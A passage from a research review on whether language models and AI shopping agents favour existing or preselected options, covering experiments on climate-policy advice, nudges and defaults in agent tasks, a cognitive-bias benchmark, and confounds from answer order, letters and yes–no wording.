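The consumer queries provide weaker evidence. Models were about four times more likely to recommend an electric car to users who said they had owned one. Ownership is a kind of status quo label, but it also suggests that the user probably knows where to charge the car and finds its range sufficient, so a good salesperson would also recommend one to them more often. Seth Wynes, the lead author, told Anthropocene Magazine that models also recommended electric cars more often to users from regions where many people already drive them. A user in Norway got that advice more often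 than a user in Canada, but in almost every region, models recommended electric cars less often than people there buy them.

This pattern looks more like conformity to local habits than attachment to a particular existing option. The study also found that 36% of the recipes models suggested were vegetarian and 21% of the heating systems they recommended were heat pumps. Neither figure measures status quo bias, because neither comes from comparing two versions of a question that differ in what the user already has. A model may suggest few heat pumps because its training data are somewhat old or because heat pumps are expensive to install, and in either case the words "your current system" would have had no effect.

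The policy questions are therefore the core of this study. They cover many more topics than the safety budget question, and there was no famous experiment on threatened species or emissions for the models to copy. They also ask the model for advice directly instead of having it simulate a respondent.

### Recommended and preselected options in agent tasks

In this field, an agent is a model that calls functions or operates a web browser instead of only writing an answer. Researchers who study agents often borrow the idea of a nudge from behavioural economics. A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options or their prices. The best-known nudge is the default, which is the option selected in advance. A default differs from the status quo, as the example of the new pension plan showed, but a model that keeps existing arrangements might well keep a preselected option too.

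Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight models on a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets. Each basket holds two or five kinds of prize, and the player knows what each kind is worth but not how many of them a basket contains. The player can uncover these numbers for 2 points each. The aim is to choose a valuable basket without using too many points to uncover numbers.

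Half of the games began with an offer of the basket that held the most prizes in total. The agent could accept, which ended the game, or decline and continue as usual. As a baseline, Cherep and colleagues recorded how often the agent in the games without an offer picked the basket they would have offered.

People picked that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. Most models were close to the human figure without the offer, but GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the offered basket almost every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose from 33% to 99%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's reached 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about 90% of the time, which is not significantly different from the human share. Cherep and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step and, in another condition, gave them records of people's games. The human examples made the models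 play more like people in other ways, but neither method removed the strong response to nudges.

Accepting the offer was also good play. The prompt told the agent that this basket was offered because it yields the most points when all prizes are equally valuable. An agent that accepts gets a basket with many prizes and spends no points on uncovering numbers. People earned about 161 points per game without the offer and 175 with it. GPT-4o went from 163 to 180, and GPT-4o Mini, which wasted many points on uncovering numbers, went from 143 to 180. Choosing at random would have earned 150, and optimal play 184. Four of the models had exactly the same average with the offer, 179.54 points, as one would expect if all four always accepted and never uncovered a number.

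Gemini 1.5 Pro's results hint at how much of the effect came from telling the model that the offered basket contained the most prizes. Unless its prompt included examples of human games, the model always declined the offer when it first appeared, so the offer itself had no immediate effect. The model could still pick the same basket later, and across all the prompts it ended up with that basket in about nine games out of ten. The information about the prizes could therefore still guide its choice after it had declined the offer.

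The offer is also not strictly a default, because the agent had to call a function to accept or decline it. In effect, Cherep and colleagues measured how strongly models follow a justified recommendation. This is useful to anyone who lets an agent shop or invest for them, but it is only indirect evidence that models favour the existing option.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested something closer to a real default and used newer models. Their agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Each agent visited a simulated online grocery and chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk, pasta and tomatoes. For one group, the shop preselected a product in every category. The agent could keep it or click on the other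 one, and could change its selection on a summary page before confirming. A control group saw the same shop with nothing preselected.

Half of the agents in the default group found one set of products preselected, and the other half found the other set. The shop also placed the two products in random positions. Agents ended up with the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off, and about 86% of the time with reasoning set to high. In the control group, a random draw decided which product counted as the target, so the corresponding figure was bound to be about 50% and does not show that the models were indifferent between the two brands of milk.

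The label effect can be calculated from these averages, regardless of which product the models preferred. Let a be the share choosing product A when A is preselected, and b the share choosing B when B is preselected. The reported 92% is the average of the two, so a + b = 1.84. When B is preselected, the share choosing A is 1 − b. Moving the default from B to A therefore raises A's share by a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1 = 0.84, or 84 percentage points. With high reasoning, the same calculation gives 72 points. Halimeh and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.70 for the default compared with the control group, averaged over both reasoning settings. This is close to the 7.5 for climate policies, but it compares choices with and without a marked option, while the climate study compares two opposite labels. The odds ratio for moving the default from one product to the other would be much larger.

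The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% with high reasoning, at which point the effect of the default disappeared. The larger models were generally less affected than the smaller ones, with an odds ratio of 4.64 compared with 15.94. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference and treat it as exploratory. When the two reasoning settings are combined, all six models kept the default significantly more often than chance.

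Agents in a third group saw one product in each category described as having the highest customer satisfaction. They chose it about 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning, even more often than agents kept a preselected product. This suggests that the agents had only weak preferences between the groceries and followed almost any cue. Preselection had nearly as large an effect as the satisfaction rating, although it is a weaker cue because it gives no information about quality. But an agent that finds a product already selected may also treat that category as finished and move on. That would be a default effect in the strict sense, because the agent would keep the product by doing nothing, without necessarily valuing it more because it was there first.

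### How the experiments support one another

Each experiment has gaps, but the gaps differ, so together the experiments make a stronger case for status quo bias than any single result would.

| Experiment | What marks the option | Mark placed on each option in turn | Version with no mark | Order of the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | wording that calls a split the present budget | yes, all four splits | none described | apparently the same throughout |
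| Wynes and colleagues, policy questions | the policy already exists | yes | none described | one proposal at a time, so no list |
| Cherep and colleagues | an offer with a reason | no, always the basket with the most prizes | yes | not swapped |
| Halimeh and colleagues | preselection on the page | yes, both products | yes | random |

The budget and climate studies cover only two of the six versions in the design. Each option is labelled as the existing choice in one version, but in only one order, and there is no neutral version. The basket game includes neutral versions but only half of the labelled ones, because the offer never went to a basket with fewer prizes. The grocery experiment includes all six versions, but its main results average over the two positions, which cancels position bias without showing how large it was.

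Position bias cannot be the general explanation, because the default still had a very large effect in the shop after random placement removed that bias. Memorised textbook results might explain the safety budget answers but are unlikely to explain the climate policy ones. Much of what happened in the basket game can be explained by a recommendation that came with a justification, but the preselected carton of milk came with none. A habit of answering "no" could affect the repeal questions, but not the budget test, where respondents picked from four splits, or the shopping test, where agents clicked on products. Someone who denies that models favour the existing option has to find a different explanation for each experiment, or show that the pattern fails in tests that rule out all these alternatives at once.

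However, the most complete design, the grocery experiment, tested a default rather than an existing choice, since nobody had been buying the preselected pasta before. The two studies that did mark an option as existing lack a neutral version and an order swap. Researchers could easily adapt Halimeh and colleagues' shop by leaving both products unselected and telling the agent which one the household currently buys. The prompt could add that the shop had picked last week's products at random, so that the current purchase doesn't reveal the household's tastes.

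## The view that models favour change or lean neither way

The results of one large benchmark point the opposite way from those of the budget, climate and shopping experiments. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Simon Malberg and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested 20 models from 2024 for 30 biases. Most of the biases ran in the same direction in the models as in people. Status quo bias was one of only two with a strongly negative average, which Malberg and colleagues read as a preference for change.

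### How the benchmark tests for the bias

All the tests concern decisions by managers. Malberg and colleagues took 25 industry groups from a standard classification and had GPT-4o name eight managerial jobs in each, then write a decision scenario for each job. They read all 200 scenarios and regenerated those for three industry groups that contained implausible ones. In one scenario, a clinical operations manager at a drug company has the first Phase 2 results and must decide whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials.

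For each bias, GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the control and treatment templates to suit the scenario. Gaps that appeared in both templates got the same text. Five test cases per scenario gave 1,000 tests per bias and 30,000 in total.

The status quo test gives a model two options, one presented as the status quo and the other as an alternative, and the model answers on a 7-point scale. The status quo label switches to the other option between control and treatment. A model shows the bias if, in both versions, it prefers whichever option is labelled the status quo.

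The appendix describes this test in a few sentences but does not print its template. The templates it does print suggest what the prompt looks like. They open with "Suppose you are", followed by a job and an organisation. The one for the bandwagon effect (following the majority) then describes two opinions and offers seven answers, from "Very likely opinion A" to "Very likely opinion B". The exact status quo wording is in the public code.

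Each model answered the two versions in independent calls at temperature 0. It could reason before choosing, and another call to the same model then extracted its answer. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests to offset position bias.

This design has a label swap, some control for order and far more variety than a single budget question, but it has no neutral condition. The quality checks were also limited for this bias. The researchers read 300 tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. Their automatic check of the inserted text covered seven other biases but not this one. If one in ten status quo prompts made no sense, a sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time.

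### Eighteen of twenty models scored below zero

Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the model favoured the option without the status quo label. The published heat map gives these averages:

| Developer | Status quo score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o −0.43, GPT-4o mini −0.31, GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.69 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B −0.55, 70B −0.53, 8B −0.61; Llama 3.2 3B +0.24, 1B −0.31 |
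| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro −0.59, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.60, Gemma 2 27B −0.48, Gemma 2 9B −0.45 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku −0.61 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large −0.57, Mistral Small −0.60 |
| Microsoft | WizardLM-2 8x22B −0.39, WizardLM-2 7B −0.59, Phi-3.5 +0.05 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B −0.26 |
| 01.AI | Yi-Large −0.57 |

The average in the heat map is −0.42, which includes a baseline that picks answers at random and scored −0.03. Without the baseline, the 20 models average −0.44. Only information bias (0.54) and the disposition effect (−0.69) have averages further from zero.

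Chance cannot explain a result this consistent. A score between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so even if the five tests from each scenario gave no more information than one, the standard error of each model's average would be at most 0.07. By that cautious standard, Phi-3.5 shows no clear lean and Llama 3.2 3B leans towards the status quo. Both are small models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, leaned towards change, but it failed to choose any option in a third of its tests across the benchmark.

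The disposition effect is the other strongly negative bias, and Malberg and colleagues also describe it as a preference for change. In people, the effect is the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. In the test, the model must choose which of two assets to sell, one that has risen or one that has fallen. Either sale changes the portfolio, so a negative score means only that the model would sell the one that has fallen. That choice may reflect the common advice to cut one's losses. The result is therefore weak evidence of a general preference for change.

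The loss aversion test is more informative. The model chooses between a certain gain and a gamble that pays more on average but can lose money. The four models with the strongest preference for the certain gain were WizardLM-2 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four still scored below zero on status quo bias, though closer to zero than most of the others. So a preference for risk does not fully explain the lean towards change. These models also leaned towards change despite their caution about losses, which is a leading explanation for status quo bias in people.

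### What a score of −0.42 measures

Most of the benchmark's tests use this formula:

m = k × (a1 − a2) / max(a1, a2)

Here a1 is the answer to the control version and a2 the answer to the treatment version. The factor k is 1 or −1 and gives the score the right sign. Dividing by the larger answer makes the score depend on where on the scale the answers fall:

- **Answers of 7 and 5:** (7 − 5) / 7 = 0.29
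- **Answers of 3 and 1:** (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67

The shift is two points in both cases, but the score more than doubles at the low end.

Malberg and colleagues also give a general formula, which replaces each answer with its distance from a reference value. They do not state which formula the status quo test uses. With answers from 1 to 7, the simple formula can only give scores between −6/7 and 6/7, or about ±0.86. The heat map shows a score of −0.95 for Gemma 2 9B on the disposition test, so that test must have used something else. The status quo test probably did as well, because both tests use a 7-point scale and swap the roles of two options.

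The random baseline also suggests that the benchmark counts the lowest answer as 0. Its scores, ignoring signs, average 0.54 over the whole benchmark. Random answers should average about 0.55 on a 7-point scale and 0.54 on the benchmark's 11-point scale if the lowest answer counts as 0, but about 0.43 and 0.45 if it counts as 1. Counting from 0 makes the scoring even more uneven, because a shift from 7 to 5 then scores 0.33 and a shift from 3 to 1 scores 1, the maximum.

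As a result, the average does not show how often the label changed a choice, or even in which direction choices moved. A hypothetical model might take 100 tests in which 1 means "very likely A" and 7 means "very likely B". In ten tests, it always follows the label, answering 1 when A is the status quo and 7 when B is. In the other ninety, it always prefers A, but answers 2 when A is the status quo and 1 when B is. Moving the label from B to A raises A's share of choices from 90% to 100%, a label effect of 10 points in favour of the status quo. But the average score is −0.36 with the simple formula, and −0.80 if the lowest answer counts as 0.

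This example is extreme, and nothing suggests that the real answers look like it. Anyone with the original answers could easily rule it out by counting how many fall on each side of the midpoint. Until someone does, the −0.42 figure is good evidence that the label moved answers away from the labelled option, but weaker evidence about which option the models would have picked.

The appendix also does not specify whether the status quo comes first in every scenario description or only in some. If it always came first, a model that favoured whichever option was described second would appear to favour change, and reversing only the seven answers below the description would not correct this. The random baseline could not reveal the problem because it chooses answers without regard to the order of the descriptions.

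### Why the direction differs between studies

The benchmark differs from the budget and climate studies in at least five ways:

| | Malberg and colleagues | Horton and colleagues | Wynes and colleagues, policy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | management decisions | one public safety budget | policies that cut emissions but harm something else |
| Role of the model | manager | survey respondent with an assigned belief | adviser |
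| Answer | 7-point scale between two options | one of four splits | for or against one proposal |
| Source of the scenarios | GPT-4o | the 1988 questionnaire | the researchers |
| Models | 20, all versions from 2024 | five, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | up to eleven, some more recent |
| Average lean | towards change | towards the status quo | towards the status quo |

The studies differ in all these respects at once, so any explanation based on a single difference is a conjecture until someone varies that feature alone. The published results do make some explanations less likely than others.

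**Model generation** cannot explain the whole difference. GPT-4o leaned towards the current split in the budget study, though less than the other four models, but scored −0.43 in the benchmark. The exact versions may differ, but they belong to the same generation. GPT-4o mini also has results on both sides. It mostly kept the current subscription in Goel's test, although the test's order and wording could have produced much of that result. A model's age could still affect how strongly it leans, which researchers could test by running the benchmark's prompts unchanged on current models.

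*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* is close to such a rerun because its scenarios draw partly on the work of Malberg and colleagues. But it counts only how often a model keeps something it should give up. A model that always favoured change would appear unbiased, so the test cannot detect the lean towards change that the older benchmark found.

GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, which could explain the lean towards change if their overall tone encourages it, for example by hinting that the company is in difficulty. The label swap might not remove that effect. It does control for GPT-4o writing one option more attractively than the other, because a better-written option gains equally with and without the label, apart from distortions in the score. The lean also does not look like a preference of GPT-4o for its own prose, because Claude 3 Haiku and both Gemini models leaned towards change more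 strongly than GPT-4o did. Researchers could test for an effect of tone by having people write the 200 scenarios while keeping the templates the same.

A more plausible explanation is the appeal of change in a management setting. Managers in business writing usually have to improve something, and a manager weighing two options often has a reason to be dissatisfied with the present one, so change sounds like progress in the benchmark. The other two studies attach a harm to change, since every alternative in the budget question takes money from a safety programme and each new climate policy comes with a stated harm.

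Adding one sentence to the prompt would test part of this. It could say that company rules require every manager to confirm or replace each arrangement once a year. The need to decide would then no longer suggest a problem, and the added sentence would not make either option better. If the lean towards change shrank, the models had probably been responding to an implication that something needed fixing.

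Changing the subject while keeping the format would test the effect of business settings more directly. Malberg and colleagues designed the framework to allow this, and their paper includes a medical version of the bandwagon test in which a cardiologist chooses between surgery and medication. A medical status quo test could use the same two options, seven answers and models.

The model's role might also matter. People expect a manager to act, while an adviser who recommends a change may be blamed if it goes wrong. A model trained to be helpful and careful could have learned both patterns. But the budget respondents favoured the current split even though they were not advisers, so a lean towards the status quo does not require that role. Researchers could isolate the effect of role by changing only the opening of each benchmark prompt, from "Suppose you are a marketing manager" to "A marketing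 manager asks for your advice".

**The answer scale** could produce a different sign even if the models would make the same choices, as the invented example showed. A 7-point scale picks up small changes in confidence that a forced choice hides, and the formula can magnify them. Replacing the seven answers with a choice between A and B would test this. It would also give the result in percentage points, which readers could compare with the label effects in other studies.

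The setting seems the most likely main cause, because it would affect nearly every model in the same direction in nearly every scenario, which would fit the results. But it makes sense to check the answer scale first, because that takes the least work and the other explanations matter less if choices did not actually move towards change.

### The case that models lean neither way

GPT-4o favours the existing option in one study and the new one in another, so it may have no general lean. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out this conflict between the benchmark and the budget study, and argues that earlier prompts often mixed status quo labels with preselected defaults and implied endorsements. Jhang's preregistered test on newer models did not confirm any effect of a status quo label that reached the minimum size of interest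 set in advance.

One result from the benchmark fits this view. In people, status quo bias is closely related to the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. Malberg and colleagues tested for this effect by asking each model for the lowest price at which it would sell an asset and the highest price it would pay for the same asset. The average score was −0.05, and individual models ranged from −0.29 to 0.16. Telling the typical model that it already owned something made little difference to its answers, although telling it that an option was the status quo made a large difference. A model with a general attachment to what exists, or a general dislike of it, would be expected to lean the same way in both tests.

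A model that leans neither way on average may ignore the label everywhere, or it may follow the label in some settings and avoid it in others, so that the effects cancel. The strong results in both directions count against the first explanation, unless design flaws produced all of them. The second is consistent with everything in the table above, but if it is correct, an average over scenarios is a poor guide to what a model will do in any one of them.

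A model with a label effect of zero in every scenario would have the same average as one with an effect of +30 points in half of them and −30 in the other half. A hundred calls for each combination of label and order would be enough to tell the two models apart in any one scenario. A study could show whether the direction depends on the setting by reporting the label effect for each scenario and including public budgets, household purchases and management decisions in one format. A company could let the first model review its suppliers without worrying about the word "current", but would have to test the second on supplier decisions specifically.

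## The view that order and wording produce the result

Some of the status quo bias that researchers report may come from the order and wording of the prompt rather than from a preference for the existing choice. A model may pick the current option because it comes first, because it carries the letter A, or because the question is worded so that answering "no" keeps it. If so, tests that balance these features should find that labeling an option as current has a much smaller effect, or none.

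This explanation is strongest for tests that always put the existing option in the same position or match it to the same answer, as Goel's test of gpt-4o-mini did. It cannot explain the grocery experiment, which did neither. For the studies in between, how much it explains largely depends on how strongly models favor certain positions or answers.

### Place in the list and letter

A model with position bias may favour an option for its place in the list or for its letter. An ordinary list doesn't separate the two, because the first option is also option A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated them in an early study of 20 models, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They used exam questions, which have a right answer, so favouring one letter lowers the model's score.

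"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" reports how models scored when every right answer was moved to the same letter. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Meta's llama-30B scored 68.2% when that letter was A and 41.2% when it was D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%), so models do not all favour the first option.

Zheng and colleagues then shuffled the letters in one test, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and removed them in another, where the model gave the text of its answer instead. For each letter, they calculated the model's accuracy on questions where that letter marked the right answer, then took the standard deviation of these accuracies. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. Most of this model's bias was therefore towards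 certain letters rather than certain positions. Some other models, including llama-30B, still clearly favoured certain positions when the letters were removed.

These biases would skew a status quo test that always labels the current option A. In a sample where each letter was right equally often, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and gpt-3.5-turbo chose it 22.5% of the time. The test would therefore make llama-30B seem to favor the status quo and gpt-3.5-turbo seem slightly averse to it. Zheng and colleagues tried telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and deserved fair consideration, but this did not help, and the spread rose to 6.1 points.

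They also proposed a correction, which assumes that a model's probability for a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ (lean towards the letter) × (belief in the option behind it)

Suppose a model's preference between options X and Y is 60 to 40 based on content alone, and its bias towards the label A over B is 70 to 30. It will choose X 78% of the time when X is labelled A and 39% of the time when X is labelled B. Dividing the label bias out of the odds gives 60% in both cases. A tester can estimate this bias by rotating the options on about 5% of the questions, then correct the remaining answers without further model calls. In a status quo test, this works only if the bias towards A stays the same when one option is described as current.

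### Measurements on later models

The models in that study are now old, but position effects have persisted. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three 2025 models shop on a simulated web page that showed eight products in two rows of four. They ran 500 scenarios in each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, each time placing the products at random and varying their prices, ratings and badges.

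They fitted a conditional logit model, as Horton and colleagues did for the safety budget. Their coefficients imply the shares below for eight identical products, each of which would get 12.5% without position bias.

| Model | Top left | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom left) |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 37% (top left) | 4% (bottom row, third column) |
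| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

If a shop always put the household's current brand at the top left, GPT-4.1 would pick that brand three times as often as chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 would pick it slightly less often than chance, even if neither model was told which brand was current.

These effects are large enough to hide or imitate the effect of a status quo label. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 2.8 for GPT-4.1, whereas the label in the budget study multiplied an option's odds by at most 2.5. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. For the same two models, moving up a row offset roughly a doubling of the price.

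Allouah and colleagues also replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favoured the first position and Gemini the third, so the bias does not come only from reading an image of a page. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A status quo test with a fixed layout could therefore have produced opposite results before and after the update, even if the effect of labelling an option as the existing choice had not changed.

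*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured order effects in three models from 2024. Each model compared 100 pairs of AI-written answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. GPT-4o-mini picked by position in 30% of the pairs, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. The figure for GPT-4o-mini is close to the 36-point order effect Goel found in the same model with subscriptions, which makes it less likely that Goel's result was specific to those products. If Qwen2.5-72B were as sensitive to order in Goel's status quo test, it could appear to keep the current product both times in about two thirds of the pairs without responding to the word "currently".

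Position seems to matter even more when a question has no right answer. On opinion questions, the three models chose the first-listed answer 77% to 79% of the time, while random choice would have given 36.8%.

### Small changes to the answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey questions reveal the cultural values of language models. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four graded answers. They reversed the order of the answers, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

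Another experiment by Khan and colleagues is relevant to any test that forces a choice. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries and also found unequal values when the model had to favour one side. When they added "no preference" to the answers, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

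Most status quo tests also force a choice. A model that rates two suppliers equally still has to name one, and the word "current" may only break the tie. A tester can check this by adding a condition that allows the answer "no preference". If the model nearly always gives that answer, whichever supplier is labeled current, the label's effect in the forced choice comes from near-ties. The effect would still matter to a company whose agent has to choose a supplier.

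Khan and colleagues also had models play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach while rating pairs of cover letters. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. This makes it more plausible that the large benchmark and the climate study conflict partly because the model acted as a manager in the first and an adviser in the second.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers to moral questions. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up, because the way the options were presented had distorted the answers.

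### When "no" keeps the status quo

A yes–no question has no list of options or letter labels, which removes position bias but leaves room for yes–no bias. The effect of that bias depends on what the question proposes. In this table, P is a policy.

| Question | P exists already? | "No" leads to | "Yes" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we adopt P? | no | status quo | change |
| Should we repeal P? | yes | status quo | change |
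| Should we keep P? | yes | change | status quo |
| Should we go on without P? | no | change | status quo |

A model that answers "no" to everything keeps the status quo in the first two rows, so a tester who asked only those questions would wrongly report complete status quo bias. Asking "Should we keep P?" would reveal the error, because this model would answer "no", favoring abolition, while a model with real status quo bias would answer "yes".

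In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models lean towards "no" and show omission bias. Their first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to PsyPost, the participants and models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

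In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule. But in the group problems, they were more willing than people to make sacrifices, such as donating money. So the models were not generally reluctant to recommend action.

In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas so that the same action sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The models again favoured inaction and also leaned towards "no", so a change of wording could reverse their advice, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In the abstract of an earlier version, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o did not lean towards "no", so testers can't assume that every model does.

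An invented example shows how rewording separates the two biases. Asked "Should I report my colleague?", a model answers "no" 70% of the time, so it recommends reporting 30% of the time. Asked "Should I stay silent?", it answers "no" 50% of the time, so it recommends reporting 50% of the time. The lean towards "no" causes the 20-point gap. Averaging the two rates gives 40%, which is roughly how often the model recommends reporting once that lean cancels out. Whether 40% is too low depends on the merits of reporting, so Cheung and colleagues needed human answers for comparison.

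People also showed omission bias, though less than the models did. They showed no clear yes–no bias, which may explain why tests borrowed from psychology often don't control for it.

The third study used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", such as whether to help a roommate. Models showed both biases there too, while people did not. This suggests that models favor inaction even when there is little to preserve, since many of these conflicts involve no existing policy or arrangement.

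The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is limited evidence that chatbot training causes the biases, because the study covered only one model family. Still, it is a reason to expect the biases to differ between developers and to change from one release to the next.

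### Could a lean towards "no" explain the climate result?

In the climate study by Wynes and colleagues, models supported policies in 70% of cases when they already existed and in 34% when they were new. Press accounts describe the questions in two ways. In one, the model decides whether to adopt a new policy or repeal an existing one. In the other, which is how Sky News Arabia reports the percentages, it agrees or disagrees with going ahead. The difference matters a great deal, because the same support implies different rates of "no":

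| Question about an existing policy | "No" when the policy exists | "No" when it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Should it be repealed? | 70% | 66% |
| Should it continue? | 30% | 66% |

If the models answered repeal questions, they said "no" at almost the same rate in both conditions, and yes–no bias could account for the entire gap. A model with no status quo bias could produce these figures if it answered "no" 68% of the time by default and had a slight preference for the policies, which would add two points of support in each condition.

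If 70% and 34% are both rates of "yes", a general tendency to answer "no" cannot produce the gap by itself, because it would reduce support for existing and new policies alike. The tendency would have to be much stronger for new policies, and a model that says "no" mainly to new things is showing something very close to status quo bias.

The word "agreed" in the Sky News Arabia report favours this second reading, but a journalist's summary is weak evidence of how the researchers phrased thousands of queries. The prompts would show which phrasing they used. If the prompts asked about repeal, the researchers could rerun them as "Should this policy continue?". Support for existing policies would fall from 70% to about 34% if the model only leans towards "no", but would stay near 70% if it only has status quo bias.

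### Separating inaction from continuity

Even a perfectly balanced set of yes–no questions can't distinguish status quo bias from omission bias, because an existing policy usually continues if nobody does anything. To separate them, a tester needs cases in which keeping the current state requires action.

Suppose a minister has to decide whether a wetland should be a protected reserve, and the outcome depends on whether she signs a single document. This table shows which outcome each bias would favour in four versions of the case.

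| Situation | Status quo bias | Omission bias | Lean towards "no", asked "Should she sign?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protected now, unless she signs a repeal | protected | protected | protected |
| 2. Protected now, but lapses unless she signs a renewal | protected | unprotected | unprotected |
| 3. Unprotected now, but becomes protected unless she signs a veto | unprotected | protected | protected |
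| 4. Unprotected now, unless she signs an order | unprotected | unprotected | unprotected |

An ordinary comparison of repeal with adoption uses only versions 1 and 4, where all three biases favour the same outcome. Versions 2 and 3 separate status quo bias from the other two. In version 2, a model must tell the minister to sign in order to keep things as they are.

The last two columns are identical because "no" always means leaving the document unsigned. To separate them, the tester also asks "Should she leave it unsigned?", which reverses the last column and leaves the other two unchanged. This gives eight prompts.

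With the two wordings averaged, an invented model might recommend protection 75%, 45%, 60% and 30% of the time in versions 1 to 4. The effect of continuity is the average of versions 1 and 2 minus the average of versions 3 and 4:

(75 + 45) / 2 − (60 + 30) / 2 = 15 points

The effect of inaction compares the versions in which protection needs no signature with those in which it does:

(75 + 60) / 2 − (45 + 30) / 2 = 30 points

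A tester with only versions 1 and 4 would report a status quo bias of 45 points, three times the effect of continuity.

If a protection in the prompt is about to lapse, the model may infer that an earlier government had doubts about it, or that the minister has forgotten the deadline. To discourage these inferences, the tester could add that every decision about reserves follows a fixed legal timetable and that the minister has read the file and will decide today.

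### What a combined category hides

Experiments by Ritov and Baron from 1992 and by Schweitzer from 1994 separated status quo bias from omission bias in people. Huang and colleagues cite these experiments, but their benchmark puts both biases into a single category, "Status Quo & Omission", which they describe as a preference for defaults and a milder judgement of omissions.

That category is one of four in a family of judgement biases, and the main scores cover whole families. When the tests included a trigger for bias, the models' answers moved on average by −4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, on a scale from 0 to 100. These averages cover 30 biases, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel. In 19.8% of the judgement tests, the answer moved by more than one step on an 11-step scale, which counted as biased. As described, this rule does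 not distinguish a move towards the existing option from a move away from it.

The data for this category come from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, in which GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B both leaned towards change. The category's average cannot show this, and readers who go by the category's name would probably assume the opposite. Huang and colleagues list base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and status quo as the subjects these data cover, so the omission half of the category probably had no tests of its own.

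Attempts to reduce the bias have the same problem. An instruction to judge objectively lowered accuracy across the judgement family by 4.4%, but the effect varied widely between biases. The published breakdown lists the five biases that improved most and the five that worsened most, and status quo bias is not among them. Huang and colleagues also changed two models' internal activations while the models were answering, which cut the judgement family's bias score by about 28%. But they derived that change from prompts about whether past examples are a good guide to the future, and random changes of the same kind worked almost as well. The result gives little reason to think that anyone has found, or can switch off, a mechanism for status quo bias.

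Separate scores would also matter to users. A model that leaned 20 points towards inaction and 20 points away from the existing choice would average zero in a combined category and appear unbiased. But in version 2 of the wetland case, both leans favour letting the protection lapse, so the model would be especially likely to choose that.

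## The view that following the label can be reasonable

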